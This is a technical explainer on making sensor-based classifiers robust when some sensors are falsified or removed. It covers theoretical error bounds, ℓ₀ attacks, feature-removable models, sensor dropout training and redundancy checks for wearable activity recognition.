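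With n sensors and no attack, the best achievable error shrinks roughly as e^(−nCt) after t measurements, where C measures how well a single sensor distinguishes the two conditions. Under the worst attack on k sensors, n becomes n − 2k, and if k is at least half of n, the error need not shrink at all. This is because, as in the noiseless proof, the attacker can make k sensors behave as if the second condition held when the first is true, or make k other sensors behave as if the first held when the second is true. These two situations differ only on the remaining n − 2k sensors.

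In one example, nine sensors each output 1 with probability 2% under one condition and 60% under the other. When all nine are genuine, each additional round of measurements divides the best achievable error by about 18 in the long run. This factor falls to about 9 if the operator removes two known sensors, and to about 5 if two unknown sensors are false.

Ren and colleagues also considered protected sensors, which no attacker can compromise. Protecting sensors raises the guaranteed rate only when fewer than 2k sensors are left unprotected. With one attack, protecting one of three sensors leaves the guaranteed rate at C, while protecting one of two raises it from zero to C.

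These results assume that every sensor can distinguish the two conditions and that all measurements are independent. Neither assumption holds for a chest device that gives nearly the same readings for standing and sitting. Measuring for longer cannot resolve the ambiguous reading in the table above, because the attacker can keep the false device's readings consistent for as long as the wearer stays still.

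### Many weak features

An attacker may be able to defeat a classifier by controlling far less than half of the input when the evidence is spread thinly across features. *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies two equally common classes whose features are normally distributed. The attacker sees the input and the true class, and can change any k of the m features by any amount. This is called an ℓ₀ attack because it is limited by the number of changes rather than their size.

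In the simplest example, the m features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and each is centred on +1/√m for one class and −1/√m for the other. Each feature becomes weaker as m increases, so the best accuracy without an attack stays at 84%. The threshold for k is about √m, up to logarithmic factors. If k grows more slowly than √(m / log m), the best accuracy approaches the same 84% as m increases. If k is larger than √m · log m, no classifier does better than a coin toss in the limit.

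For m = 10,000 features, √m is 100, or 1% of the input. By contrast, 10,000 noiseless copies of one sensor could withstand 4,999 false values. The difference arises because the two bell curves for any one feature overlap almost completely, so the attacker can make the feature's distribution the same in both classes by replacing only a small share of the values. This takes about 80 changes on average, after which none of the features carries any information about the class.

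Below the threshold, a method called truncation protects the classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, sorts the results, discards the k highest and the k lowest, and adds up the rest. Wildly false values are discarded, and any false value that remains can be no larger than a genuine one might have been. In an ordinary weighted sum, a single false feature can determine the result.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, extended the result from Gaussian noise to a broad family of noise distributions. The features are still independent and equally informative, and the threshold is again √m. In the limit, an attack on m^c features is harmless if c is below one half and reduces every classifier to guessing if c is above it.

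When features differ in strength, keeping the most informative one can make a classifier less robust. In another example from the 2021 paper, one feature has a signal of about m^(−1/3) and all the others have signals of about m^(−1/2). The truncating classifier can withstand about m^(1/3) changes if it keeps the strong feature and about m^(1/2) if it drops it. For a million features, dropping it raises the limit from roughly 100 changes to roughly 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Accuracy hardly falls, because the strong feature contributes so little of the total signal. With other mixtures of strong and weak features, the error rises gradually with k, without a sharp threshold, and a designer who wants more protection has to give up informative features and some accuracy in normal use.

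The threshold applies to very large m, so it gives no usable limit for a handful of worn sensors. Even with 10,000 equal features and a single change, the 2021 paper's upper bound on the error exceeds 50%, so it guarantees nothing. The activity-recognition data have only 23 features, and an attacker who takes over one wrist or ankle device controls nine of them. The proof that truncation is optimal also assumes that the features are independent within each class, which is unlikely for channels on the same moving limb. Delgosha and colleagues left the correlated case open.

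These classifiers take their weights from the features' distributions, which a designer rarely knows. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from inputs altered by a simulated attacker. For independent bell-curve features, the combination comes close to the lowest possible error as m grows. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that the designer then doesn't need to choose which features to drop, because training can set their weights to zero.

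## How is a classifier trained to work with some sensors removed?

The limits above apply to the best possible classifier. A real neural network comes close to them only if it has been trained to handle missing sensors. Otherwise, it can fail when one sensor drops out, even if the others provide enough information to identify the class.

### Zero is also a reading

An ordinary network needs a number in every input position, so an operator can't simply leave a sensor out. The easiest substitute is zero, but the network processes a zero as a real measurement. For an ankle device, zero acceleration on all three axes indicates free fall, because an accelerometer at rest still registers gravity. Zero rotation on all three axes is normal for someone standing. A magnetic field of zero on all three axes would mean that the Earth's field had vanished. No volunteer was ever in the state these nine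 zeros describe, so the network's training gives no reason to expect a sensible answer. If the designer has first shifted every feature so that its average is zero, the zeros describe an average ankle instead. That is less strange, but it still counts as evidence for some activities and against others.

Setting features to zero also affects the later layers of the network. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. Setting a feature to zero removes its product from the total, as intended, but the total then tends to be the wrong size for the later layers, whose weights suit sums over all the features.

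### The feature-removable model

In 2023, Kurniawan and colleagues introduced the feature-removable model (FRM), a network that accepts any subset of the features. They designed it to find compromised sensors by comparing its answers with and without a sensor group, but it can also serve as the classifier once the operator has removed a group. They started from their existing activity-recognition network and changed only its first layer, its last layer and its training. The finished model works as follows:

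1. The operator marks the features to exclude, and the model sets them to zero.
2. The first layer scales up the sums from the remaining features.
3. The middle layers work as before.
4. The last layer gives each activity its own output between 0 and 1.
5. The model reports every activity whose output exceeds 0.60, so it may report several or none.

With N_all features in total and N_selected still in use, unit i of the first layer computes

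output = a( (N_all / N_selected) · Σ w_ki x_k + b_i )

where x_k is feature k, w_ki is its weight, b_i is the constant and a is the activation function. Removing the ankle device leaves 14 of the 23 features, so the scaling factor is 23/14, or 1.64. It is the same for the wrist device and 23/18, or 1.28, for the chest device. If every feature contributes 0.1 to a sum, the full sum is 2.3 and the sum without the ankle is 1.4. Multiplying 1.4 by 23/14 restores 2.3.

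The scaling comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. Scaling is correct on average if the missing features are a random sample of all the features, but the nine features of one device are not. If the ankle features contributed nothing to a particular sum, the factor wrongly inflates that sum by 64%. Scaling is therefore only a rough correction, and training has to compensate for the remaining error.

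The last layer must handle cases where data from the remaining sensors are not enough to identify the activity. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which forces the outputs to add up to 1, so two indistinguishable activities get about 0.5 each. The FRM instead applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to each activity's score z separately. Both outputs can then be high, indicating that the wearer is either standing or sitting.

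During training, Kurniawan and colleagues excluded randomly chosen features while keeping the true activity as the correct answer. The training minimised the loss

L = −Σ w(t_i) [ t_i log y_i + (1 − t_i) log(1 − y_i) ]

where y_i is the output for activity i, and t_i is 1 for the true activity and 0 for the other eleven. The weight w is 20 for the true activity and 1 for the others. An output of 0.1 for the true activity therefore adds 46 to the loss, while an output of 0.9 for a false one adds only 2.3. This pushes the model to include every activity that is still possible.

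A designer who expects to lose whole devices should remove whole devices during training, rather than single features. If each feature were removed independently with a probability of one half, all nine ankle features would be missing together in only one of 512 training examples. With a probability of 20%, this would happen about once in two million examples. In nearly all examples, the network could still rely on some of the ankle features.

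### What the outputs mean

The unequal weights change the meaning of the outputs. Suppose that, given the remaining readings, the true probability of an activity is p. An output of y for this activity then has an expected loss of

−20p log y − (1 − p) log(1 − y)

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to y is zero, which is where 20p / y = (1 − p) / (1 − y). Solving for y gives the ideal output:

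y = 20p / (20p + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, the model multiplies p/(1 − p) by 20.

| True probability p | Ideal output y |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.51 |
| 7% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.99 |

An output of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of about 50%, and the 0.60 threshold to about 7%. Anyone who reads the outputs as probabilities will greatly overestimate the model's confidence. The formula p = y / (20 − 19y) converts an output y back into a probability p if the network has come close to minimizing its loss.

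Because the threshold is low, a model with no information would report all twelve activities if they were equally likely. Each would have a probability of 8.3% and an ideal output of 0.65.

An FRM can easily achieve high recall, since a model that always reports every activity has a recall of 100%. Precision is more informative because Kurniawan and colleagues counted each extra activity in an answer as a false positive. If removing sensors made two equally common activities indistinguishable, an ideal FRM would report both whenever either occurred, and the precision for each would be 50%.

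### Accuracy with one device removed

Preparing the model for removal barely affected its performance while all the sensors worked. With all 23 features, the FRM's precision averaged 98% and its recall 99%, compared with 98% for both in the original network. With any one device removed, average recall stayed at 99%. Each removal caused only one of the low precisions described earlier, such as 71% for stair-climbing without the ankle device. The other eleven activities had a precision of at least 99%. The paper gives an average precision of 99% without the chest device, but its values for the twelve individual activities average 97%.

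Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the 71% to the ankle readings being essential for telling the classes apart. Two things are evidence against this: the chest-only model from 2022 recognised stair-climbing almost perfectly, and the errors have the wrong pattern. For every 100 windows of stair-climbing, the FRM attached the label "climbing stairs" to about 40 windows of other activities. An ideal FRM adds this label only when the probability of climbing is at least 7%, so the readings that led to those 40 false labels would also have to occur in at least three of the 100 genuine climbing windows. The model would have given those windows the other activity's label as well. If the other activity was walking, the precision for walking would have fallen to about 97%, but it was 100%. Unless the confusion was spread thinly over several activities, the model had not learned to use the available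 information, or what it learned did not carry over to the two test volunteers.

Differences of a few percentage points in this experiment mean little. Precision for jogging rose from 95% with all the sensors to 99% or 100% with any one device removed, even though extra genuine readings should not make an activity harder to recognise.

### Separate models and estimated readings

A designer could train a separate model for each set of sensors that might remain, instead of one flexible model. Each model could be trained only on the inputs it would use, and none would receive zeros in place of missing readings. With three devices and at most one removal, this takes four models. Covering every non-empty subset takes 7 models for three devices, 1,023 for ten devices, and more than eight million for 23 features that can be removed individually. Separate models are practical for a few devices, and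 the chest-only model's success with stair-climbing suggests they may also be more accurate.

Another option is imputation: estimating the missing readings and giving the completed set to an ordinary classifier. The classifier can stay as it is, but the completed input no longer shows which values are estimates. Suppose the remaining sensors cannot distinguish standing from sitting, and the missing ankle device would have shown a vertical shin for standing and a sloping shin for sitting. The estimate with the lowest average squared error lies between the two, so it may match neither posture and resemble a third activity, such as bending the knees. If the estimator instead picks one of the two plausible values, the classifier will give a confident answer that is wrong about half the time. An FRM can report both postures, which is more useful to an operator who needs to know that the answer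 is uncertain.

### Training for random deletions or for the worst one

Researchers studied feature removal in simpler classifiers well before the FRM. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) warned against giving any single feature too much weight when sensors can fail. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the most damaging deletion of K features removes the K largest contributions to the correct answer. Their minimax method, FDROP, chooses the weights that minimise the loss after this worst-case deletion.

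van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, trained for the average case instead. Their method assumes that each feature disappears independently with probability q, and it divides the surviving features by 1 − q, much as the FRM scales up its sums. A designer could approximate this by training on many randomly damaged copies of each example. For some loss functions, though, a formula gives the exact average over infinitely many copies. For squared error, with weights w_d, features x_d and a target value t, the average loss for one example is

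(Σ w_d x_d − t)² + (q / (1 − q)) · Σ w_d² x_d²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty, which is why random deletion leads a model to use redundant sensors. Suppose two identical sensors both read 1 when the target is 1. Weights of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do weights of ½ and ½, so ordinary training does not favor either pair. The penalty is q/(1 − q) for the first pair and half as much for the second, so training with random deletion splits the weight equally between the sensors. With n identical sensors, an equal split divides the penalty by n.

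To compare the two approaches, van der Maaten and colleagues deleted random pixels from the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With half of the pixels missing, average-case training improved on ordinary training by 40%, 47% and 60% for three loss functions. The best of the three also beat FDROP at every deletion level, but it used a different loss function from FDROP. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*, ruled out this difference as the explanation by applying average-case training to the loss function that FDROP uses. Average-case training still did better than FDROP whenever more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

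Average-case training had an advantage in these tests because it minimises the average loss under random deletion, which is almost exactly what the tests measured. Both teams also chose the training deletion rate separately for each test level, using validation images with the same share of missing pixels. Worst-case training protects against deletions that almost never happen by chance. If ten pixels are crucial, deleting half the pixels at random removes all ten in only about one in a thousand images. Full protection would also be impossible at that level, because the strokes of a digit cover well under half of the image and someone free to choose the deleted pixels could remove them all.

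The result does not carry over to an attack, because an attacker who chooses which device to compromise also chooses which device the operator will later have to remove. Suppose one classifier is 99% accurate without the chest device, 99% without the wrist device and 66% without the ankle device, while another is 85% accurate after any of the three removals. The first has the better average, 88%, but an attacker who takes over the ankle device reduces its accuracy to 66%. Neither team tested deletions chosen by an attacker. Van der Maaten and colleagues concentrated on random deletion because they considered the worst case much rarer in practice, which is reasonable for flat batteries and broken cables.

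The FRM's random removal also trains for the average case, so performance can be high on average but weak for one activity. With only three devices, a designer could train for the worst case by computing the loss after removing each device in turn and minimising the largest of the three losses. This would be far less pessimistic than preparing for the worst choice of pixels to remove from among hundreds.

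### Why networks leave redundant sensors unused

Ordinary training often fails to use redundancy because it stops improving the classifier once one good source of information is enough. *FeatureBoost* (2000) gives the example of a network that learns to steer a car by the edges of the road but not by the painted stripes, because the edges are sufficient in the training data. When the edges disappear in a tunnel or behind a truck, the network cannot use the stripes that remain. Researchers call this tendency to rely on the easiest sufficient pattern "simplicity bias".

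Once a network can classify well using one sensor, it effectively stops learning from a second, slower-to-learn sensor because the training updates become so small. With the most common loss function for classifiers, each update is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true class. When the first sensor raises that probability from 50% to 99%, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the weights for the second sensor change fifty times more slowly.

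The same thing can happen between whole types of input, or modalities, such as video and sound. *Diversity through Bounded Agreement* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dominant modality can suppress a weaker one during training. The paper compares eight training methods on recordings of acted emotions. Across the methods, the video part's accuracy on its own ranged from 38% to 72%, while the sound part's stayed between 55% and 63%. The video was the same in every case, so a lack of information in it cannot explain the low figures.

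Xia and colleagues also tested activity recognition with three radio sensors: millimetre-wave radar, WiFi and RFID tags. In one existing system, WiFi alone was 77.3% accurate, but adding RFID lowered accuracy to 74.6%. An ideal classifier would never do worse with an extra sensor, since it could ignore it. Xia and colleagues then added two penalties to the training. One applies when the network's internal descriptions of different examples are too close together, and the other when two sensors' descriptions of the same example are too far apart. Accuracy with WiFi alone rose to 83.6%, and the average over all seven combinations of sensors rose from 79.6% to 83.4%. Adding RFID to WiFi still lowered accuracy by nearly three points.

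Training a classifier on several sensors together can make each sensor less useful on its own. In *MER-DG*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) trained separate networks to recognise kitchen activities from video, from sound and from both together. They then tested the video and sound parts of the joint network separately.

| Network | Video only, familiar kitchens | Video only, new kitchens | Sound only, familiar kitchens | Sound only, new kitchens |
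|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 76.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% | 44.2% |
| Trained jointly | 73.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 42.3% |
| Trained jointly, with added penalty | 75.9% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 43.7% |

Yarici and AlRegib attribute the loss to joint training, which they say favours features that help only in combination. In a quiet kitchen, for example, the sound of chopping always coincides with the sight of the knife moving, and a network can learn to depend on that match. They added a penalty that keeps the features in each part of the network varied, and it recovered most of the loss. The same penalty made almost no difference to networks trained on video or sound alone, which supports the view that joint training caused the damage. The losses are only two to three points, so the joint network had still learned from both sources. But in new kitchens, the complete joint network was 59.1%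 accurate, slightly worse than the separate video network. The penalty raised its accuracy to 62.8%.

### Removing whole sensors during training

The most direct way to train a classifier for missing sensors is to remove whole sensors at random during training, which is called sensor dropout or modality dropout. The network then regularly has to classify without the sensor it relies on most, so the training updates for the other sensors stay large.

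Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, applied the method to a system with highly redundant sensors. A roadside radio station chooses which of 64 narrow beams to point at a passing vehicle, using a camera, LiDAR and the vehicle's GPS position. Networks with a single sensor chose the best beam 47% of the time with the camera, and 45% with either LiDAR or GPS. A network with all three did so 48% of the time. Losing one or two sensors should therefore lower accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the combined network performed poorly when this happened.

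Hosseini and colleagues then erased all the data from one or two sensors in 15% of the training examples. The new network was more accurate for every combination of missing sensors, and its accuracy with all three rose slightly, to 49%. Both networks had a separate output for each sensor, with its own term in the loss, so these outputs cannot explain the improvement. In a simpler design that merged the three inputs at the start, however, sensor dropout lowered accuracy from 49% to 47% when all sensors were working.

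The researchers also trained a version on blurred images, thinned-out LiDAR data, drifting GPS positions and combinations of faults. Its largest gain was 32 percentage points, when LiDAR was missing and the camera image was blurred. Most tests used the same kinds of damage as the training, but this version also did better than the original when the blur, thinning or drift was more severe than in training.

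Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, measured how the benefit of training with sensors removed changes as more sensors disappear. The network had to detect whether a short recording contains an event. The data came from earthquake monitors, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole and vibration sensors on machines, all converted to eight channels. Training removed each channel with a probability of 20% but always kept at least one. Kurosawa reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen recording with an event a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

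| Network | All 8 channels | 4 channels lost | 7 channels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurosawa's network, no sensor dropout | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| Kurosawa's network, sensor dropout | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Plain convolutional network, sensor dropout | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| Temporal convolutional network, sensor dropout | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Small Transformer, sensor dropout | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

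Training with sensor dropout raised the AUC of Kurosawa's network from 0.741 to 0.982 when four channels were lost. The four remaining channels contained nearly all the necessary information, but the network trained without dropout had not learned to use it. When seven channels were lost, dropout raised the AUC only from 0.543 to 0.586.

A single channel still carries useful information, since the convolutional networks reached about 0.75 with one channel and the same kind of training. The low figure is probably due to the training itself. When each channel is removed with a probability of 20%, exactly seven of the eight disappear in about one recording out of 12,000. The training set had about 20,000 recordings, so this happened only once or twice in each pass through the data. Removing more channels during training might raise the result, although Kurosawa did not test this. The figures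 are averages over random choices of the lost channels, so an attacker who chose them could do more damage.

Sensor dropout also made Kurosawa's network more robust to noise. When the noise was about three times as strong as the signal, the AUC was 0.899 with sensor dropout and 0.603 without it. The two convolutional networks had the same training and performed better with missing channels, but their AUC fell to about 0.51 at this noise level, so tolerance to missing sensors doesn't guarantee tolerance to noisy ones.

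Across these studies, better training recovered accuracy where the remaining sensors still carried information about the class, but training cannot make up for a lack of redundancy in the sensors. If one of the two switch sensors in the staircase-lamp example failed, even a perfectly trained FRM would give both "on" and "off" an output of 0.95 every time. Further training could not determine which was correct, but adding a second sensor on the same switch or a light sensor next to the lamp could.

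## How can redundancy be checked before an attack?

Designers need to know before an attack whether a system can work without a particular sensor, because during an attack it is too late to add another. In 2024, Kurniawan and colleagues therefore proposed using the FRM to measure redundancy in advance. The designer removes one sensor group, runs the model on recordings of a known activity, and checks how strongly the model predicts each wrong activity.

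### Criticality

Let D_i be the set of recordings of class i. Let Y_j^g(d) be the FRM's output for class j on recording d without sensor group g. The criticality of g for telling i from j is the average of these outputs:

C_g(i,j) = (1 / |D_i|) Σ Y_j^g(d)

The sum runs over all the recordings in D_i, and |D_i| is the number of recordings. Suppose there are four recordings of walking, and without the ankle device the model's outputs for "climbing stairs" are 0.96, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.80. The criticality of the ankle device for this pair is then 3.60/4, or 0.90. If the outputs without the wrist device are 0.02, 0.00, 0.05 and 0.01, the wrist device's criticality is 0.02. The order of the classes matters because C_g(walking, climbing) uses recordings of walking and C_g(climbing, walking) uses recordings of climbing.

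Kurniawan and colleagues calculated criticality for the three-device system. Twelve activities make 132 ordered pairs, so three devices give 396 values, of which 369 are below 0.10. Nine are above 0.50:

| Device removed | True activity | Wrong activity | Criticality | With the activities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | Walking | Climbing stairs | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Ankle | Standing | Raising the arms | 0.76 | 0.01 |
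| Ankle | Bending at the waist | Bending the knees | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Ankle | Walking | Bending the knees | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Wrist | Raising the arms | Standing | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Standing | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Raising the arms | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Chest | Standing | Raising the arms | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the system has enough redundancy for most pairs of activities. The exceptions are walking and stair-climbing, which are hard to distinguish without the ankle device, and sitting, standing and arm-raising, which are hard to distinguish without the wrist device. A system that has to separate these activities would need more sensors.

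### What a criticality of 0.91 means

The FRM's training inflates its outputs, so a criticality of 0.91 doesn't correspond to a 91% probability of climbing. For a probability p, an ideal FRM outputs y = 20p / (1 + 19p). If the output were 0.91 for every recording of walking, the probability of climbing would be 0.91 / (20 − 19 × 0.91), or 0.34, each time.

The outputs vary between recordings, so the average output gives only a range for the average probability. Both ends of the range follow from the concave shape of the curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens.

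- **Lower bound.** On a concave curve, the average of several outputs is never higher than the output for the average probability. The average probability must therefore be high enough to give an output of at least 0.91, which takes a probability of at least 0.34.
- **Upper bound.** The curve starts at 0 when p is 0 and reaches 1 when p is 1. Because it is concave, it never falls below the straight line between those points, so y is never less than p. The average probability therefore cannot exceed the average output, 0.91.

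The average would reach 0.91 only if the model gave climbing a probability of 1 in 91% of the recordings and 0 in the other 9%. Kurniawan and colleagues highlight criticality values above 0.50. By the same calculation, a criticality of 0.50 corresponds to an average probability between 5% and 50%. Low values are easier to interpret, since a criticality of 0.02 means that an ideal model gives the wrong activity an average probability of at most 2%.

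The range is narrower when the two activities are equally common. Let p(x) and q(x) now be the probabilities of the reading x under walking and climbing, and let s(x) be the sum of its probabilities under all twelve activities. If all twelve are equally common, an ideal model gives climbing the probability q(x)/s(x). Its average over the recordings of walking is

Σ p(x) q(x) / s(x)

Swapping the two activities leaves this sum unchanged, so an ideal model assigns the same average probability to climbing during walking as it does to walking during climbing. The sum cannot exceed one half, because each term is at most (p(x) + q(x)) / 4.

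The published values break both rules. The data contain 3,072 recordings of walking and 3,072 of climbing per volunteer. For this pair, the value of 0.91 requires an average probability of at least 0.34, but the reverse value of 0.21 allows at most 0.21. For sitting and standing without the wrist device, the value of 0.97 requires at least 0.62, which is above the limit of one half, and the reverse value allows at most 0.05. An ideal model could produce such gaps only if the recordings used for the check were very unlike the population. More likely, the FRM was far from ideal for these pairs.

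The single-device models from 2022 support this explanation, since the chest device alone was enough to recognise walking and climbing, and the ankle device alone was enough for sitting. High criticality can therefore reflect a weakness in the model even when the sensors are redundant. A large difference between the two directions, for activities that are equally common, is an easily checked warning sign of this weakness.

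### Problems with the published values

The table also appears to contain a copying error. For standing, sitting and lying down, the values without the ankle device are identical to those without the chest device. In each set, 29 of the 33 values are zero, and those could easily match, but the other four (0.14, 0.76, 0.03 and 0.08) are very unlikely to match to two decimal places as well. The table doesn't show which set is correct.

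The 0.76 is one of the copied values. Kurniawan and colleagues don't discuss it, although it is well above 0.50. It would mean that the model often mistakes standing for arm-raising while the wrist device is still working. The wrist model from 2022 recognised at least 99% of each activity, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the cause here too.

It is also unclear which recordings the researchers used to calculate the criticality values. They list data from all ten volunteers without stating whether they kept those recordings out of training. If they did not, the many values near zero may be too optimistic for a new wearer. Kurniawan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Network Forensics of Ransomware and Sensor Integrity in Machine Learning*, repeats the analysis. In Chapter 4, Kurniawan specifies that volunteers 9 and 10 were the targets of the attacks and that the other eight supplied the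 training data, but not which recordings were used for the criticality values.

The same chapter gives the FRM's precision after each removal, which can be used to test the criticality values. The model reports an activity when its output exceeds 0.60. If a share f of the walking recordings exceeds that threshold for climbing, their average output for climbing is at most f + 0.60 (1 − f), because outputs cannot be higher than 1. An average of 0.91 therefore requires f to be at least 0.775. For every 100 recordings of climbing, at least 77 recordings of walking would then be labelled "climbing stairs", and the precision for that label could not exceed about 56%, but the thesis gives 71%.

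The criticality values also set a lower limit on precision, because each false label needs an output above 0.60. Without the chest device, the values for wrongly suggesting knee-bending add up to only 0.06 over the other eleven activities, which allows about 10 false labels per 100 recordings of knee-bending. The precision should therefore be at least 91%, or 84% after allowing for rounding, but the thesis gives 75%.

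| Device removed | Label | Precision implied by criticality | Precision in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | Climbing stairs | at most about 56% | 71% |
| Wrist | Standing | at most about 35% | 100% |
| Wrist | Raising the arms | at most about 56% | 99% |
| Chest | Bending the knees | at least about 91% | 75% |

These figures cannot all describe one model tested on one set of recordings, although Kurniawan presents them as results for the same system. The researchers may have retrained the FRM before calculating criticality, and the new model may have had different weaknesses. If so, criticality depends heavily on the training run, and a designer should train several models before buying more sensors. If even one of them reliably separates two activities on new people, the remaining sensors are sufficient to tell those activities apart. The designer also has to check recall, because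 a model that never reports any activity has a criticality of zero for every pair.

Even a correct table could hide a vulnerable person, because criticality is an average. Suppose one volunteer in ten sits and stands in ways that the remaining sensors cannot distinguish. If the output for the wrong activity is 0.95 for that person and 0 for everyone else, the criticality is 0.095, which looks harmless. That person would still have no redundancy to protect them from an attack. Calculating criticality separately for each volunteer would reveal the problem, as would counting the recordings in which the output for the wrong activity exceeds the threshold.

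The published values also cover the loss of only one device at a time. If the wrist and ankle devices run the same operating system, the designer has to calculate criticality for both together. A low value for each device doesn't guarantee a low value for the pair, since each may have compensated for the loss of the other.

### Retraining without the sensors

A more direct check is to train a new classifier on only the remaining sensors and test it on people who were not in the training data. A good result shows that those sensors carry enough information, at least for people like those tested. A poor result doesn't prove that they carry too little, because the classifier may just have been trained poorly.

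*HARNode*, a system of small motion sensors, shows how much the choice of test data matters. *HARNode* (2025) describes a study in which ten people wore eleven sensor nodes while they walked on level ground or approached a staircase. The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, for each of the 2,048 possible combinations of nodes. They report the most accurate combination of each size:

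| Nodes | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.06% | 88.74% |
| 7 | 98.38% | 90.53% |
| 11 | 98.01% | 90.99% |

Neighbouring recordings overlapped by 75%, so a random split puts near-copies of many test recordings in the training data. Under that split, eight of the eleven nodes seem superfluous. When the researchers tested each person with a model trained on the other nine people, accuracy fell by seven to nine percentage points, and it was about two points higher with all eleven nodes than with the best three. This difference is uncertain because the results varied by four to six points between people.

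The same problem affects MHealth, the data set that the Osaka researchers used. *W-JEPA* (2026) tested several methods on it using only the wrist device's six accelerometer and gyroscope channels. Every method scored lower when the test volunteers were absent from the training data.

An attacker chooses which nodes the operator loses, so a security check needs the worst combination of each size rather than the best. In *HARNode*, the best single node was 95.39% accurate, but the right foot alone was only 90.26% accurate. A designer who wants the system to survive the loss of any two of its eleven nodes needs the worst result among the 55 combinations of nine. Testing those combinations, the eleven single removals and the full set takes 67 models, far fewer than the 2,048 possible subsets of the nodes.

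Retraining doesn't always give the most accurate classifier for the remaining sensors. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) compared two models that describe activities in words. One was trained on sensors at all 15 body positions and then tested with only a few of them, while the other was trained only on those few. Training on all the positions made the system more robust when many were missing. A designer who only retrains may therefore underestimate the redundancy.

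The result of a removal test also depends on how the model was trained. In *HeteroWear* (2026), a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of the signals kept 73.9% of its score on average as sensors were removed, while a model trained with changing sets of sensors kept 81.1%. Both models used the same sensors, so a removal test always measures the model as well as the redundancy. The best result from several training methods is therefore the most informative.

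### Estimating the lost information

Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right. A designer can also estimate how much information a removal costs, using the last term of the chain rule:

I(Y;X_g | X_rest) = H(Y | X_rest) − H(Y | X)

Here H is the average uncertainty about the class, in bits, that remains once the readings are known. It is hard to calculate directly because a ten-second recording without the ankle device contains 7,000 numbers (500 readings of 14 features), and ten volunteers don't provide enough data to estimate how often each combination occurs.

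A trained classifier provides an indirect estimate. For each test recording, the designer takes the probability that the classifier gave to the true class and calculates −log₂ of it. The average of these values is the log loss, which is never lower than H, apart from chance variation in the test data. If the log loss is 0.05 bits with all the sensors and 0.20 bits without the ankle device, removing the device adds an estimated 0.15 bits of uncertainty. Either loss may exceed the true uncertainty by an unknown amount, so this estimate can be too high or too low.

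The loss after the removal is more useful than the difference. The lowest possible error rate is at most half of H, with H in bits. So if the log loss is 0.20 bits after the ankle device is removed, some classifier could achieve an error rate of at most 10% without it. A high loss doesn't rule out such a classifier, for the same reason that a retrained classifier's low accuracy doesn't.

An average over all the activities can hide a pair that has become indistinguishable. With twelve equally common activities, the total uncertainty is 3.58 bits. If two of them become impossible to tell apart and the others stay fully distinguishable, one bit is missing in a sixth of the recordings, an average of only 0.17 bits. The designer should repeat the calculation for each pair, using only recordings of those two activities and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. This needs no further training,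 but the designer would first have to convert an FRM's outputs to probabilities.

### Proving that one group cannot change the answer

All of these checks rely on recorded data, so they reveal little about unrecorded readings. A formal proof can cover every possible input. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to satisfy what they call a redundancy property. One classifier detects spam accounts on Twitter from 15 features, eight of which a spammer can change at little cost. The researchers divided these eight into four groups, one of which contains the two features that measure how many links an account posts.

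The property requires that if the classifier identifies an account as spam with at least 98% confidence, a spammer can't make the account pass as genuine by changing the features in only one group, however large the changes. This must hold even if the operator doesn't know which group is false, so in this respect the property demands more than tolerance to removal.

The classifier is a list of rules, each of which adds a fixed number to a score when its conditions hold. This makes an exact check possible:

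1. The verifier represents each condition and each rule by a variable that is either 0 or 1, with one set of variables for the original account and another for the altered one.
2. It adds the requirements that the two accounts differ in only one group, that the original is confidently identified as spam, and that the altered one passes as genuine.
3. A standard solver for such problems searches for values that meet all the requirements.
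4. If none exist, the property holds for every possible account. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample, and the training adjusts the rules to exclude it.

An ordinary tree-based classifier caught 87.0% of the spam accounts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the genuine ones, but it did not satisfy the property. The classifier trained for redundancy caught 85.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network against simulated attacks on the same property, but a further attack still found a counterexample. However, training a verified classifier on these data took a median of 29 hours, compared with one minute for an ordinary one, and the procedure can end without finding a classifier that qualifies.

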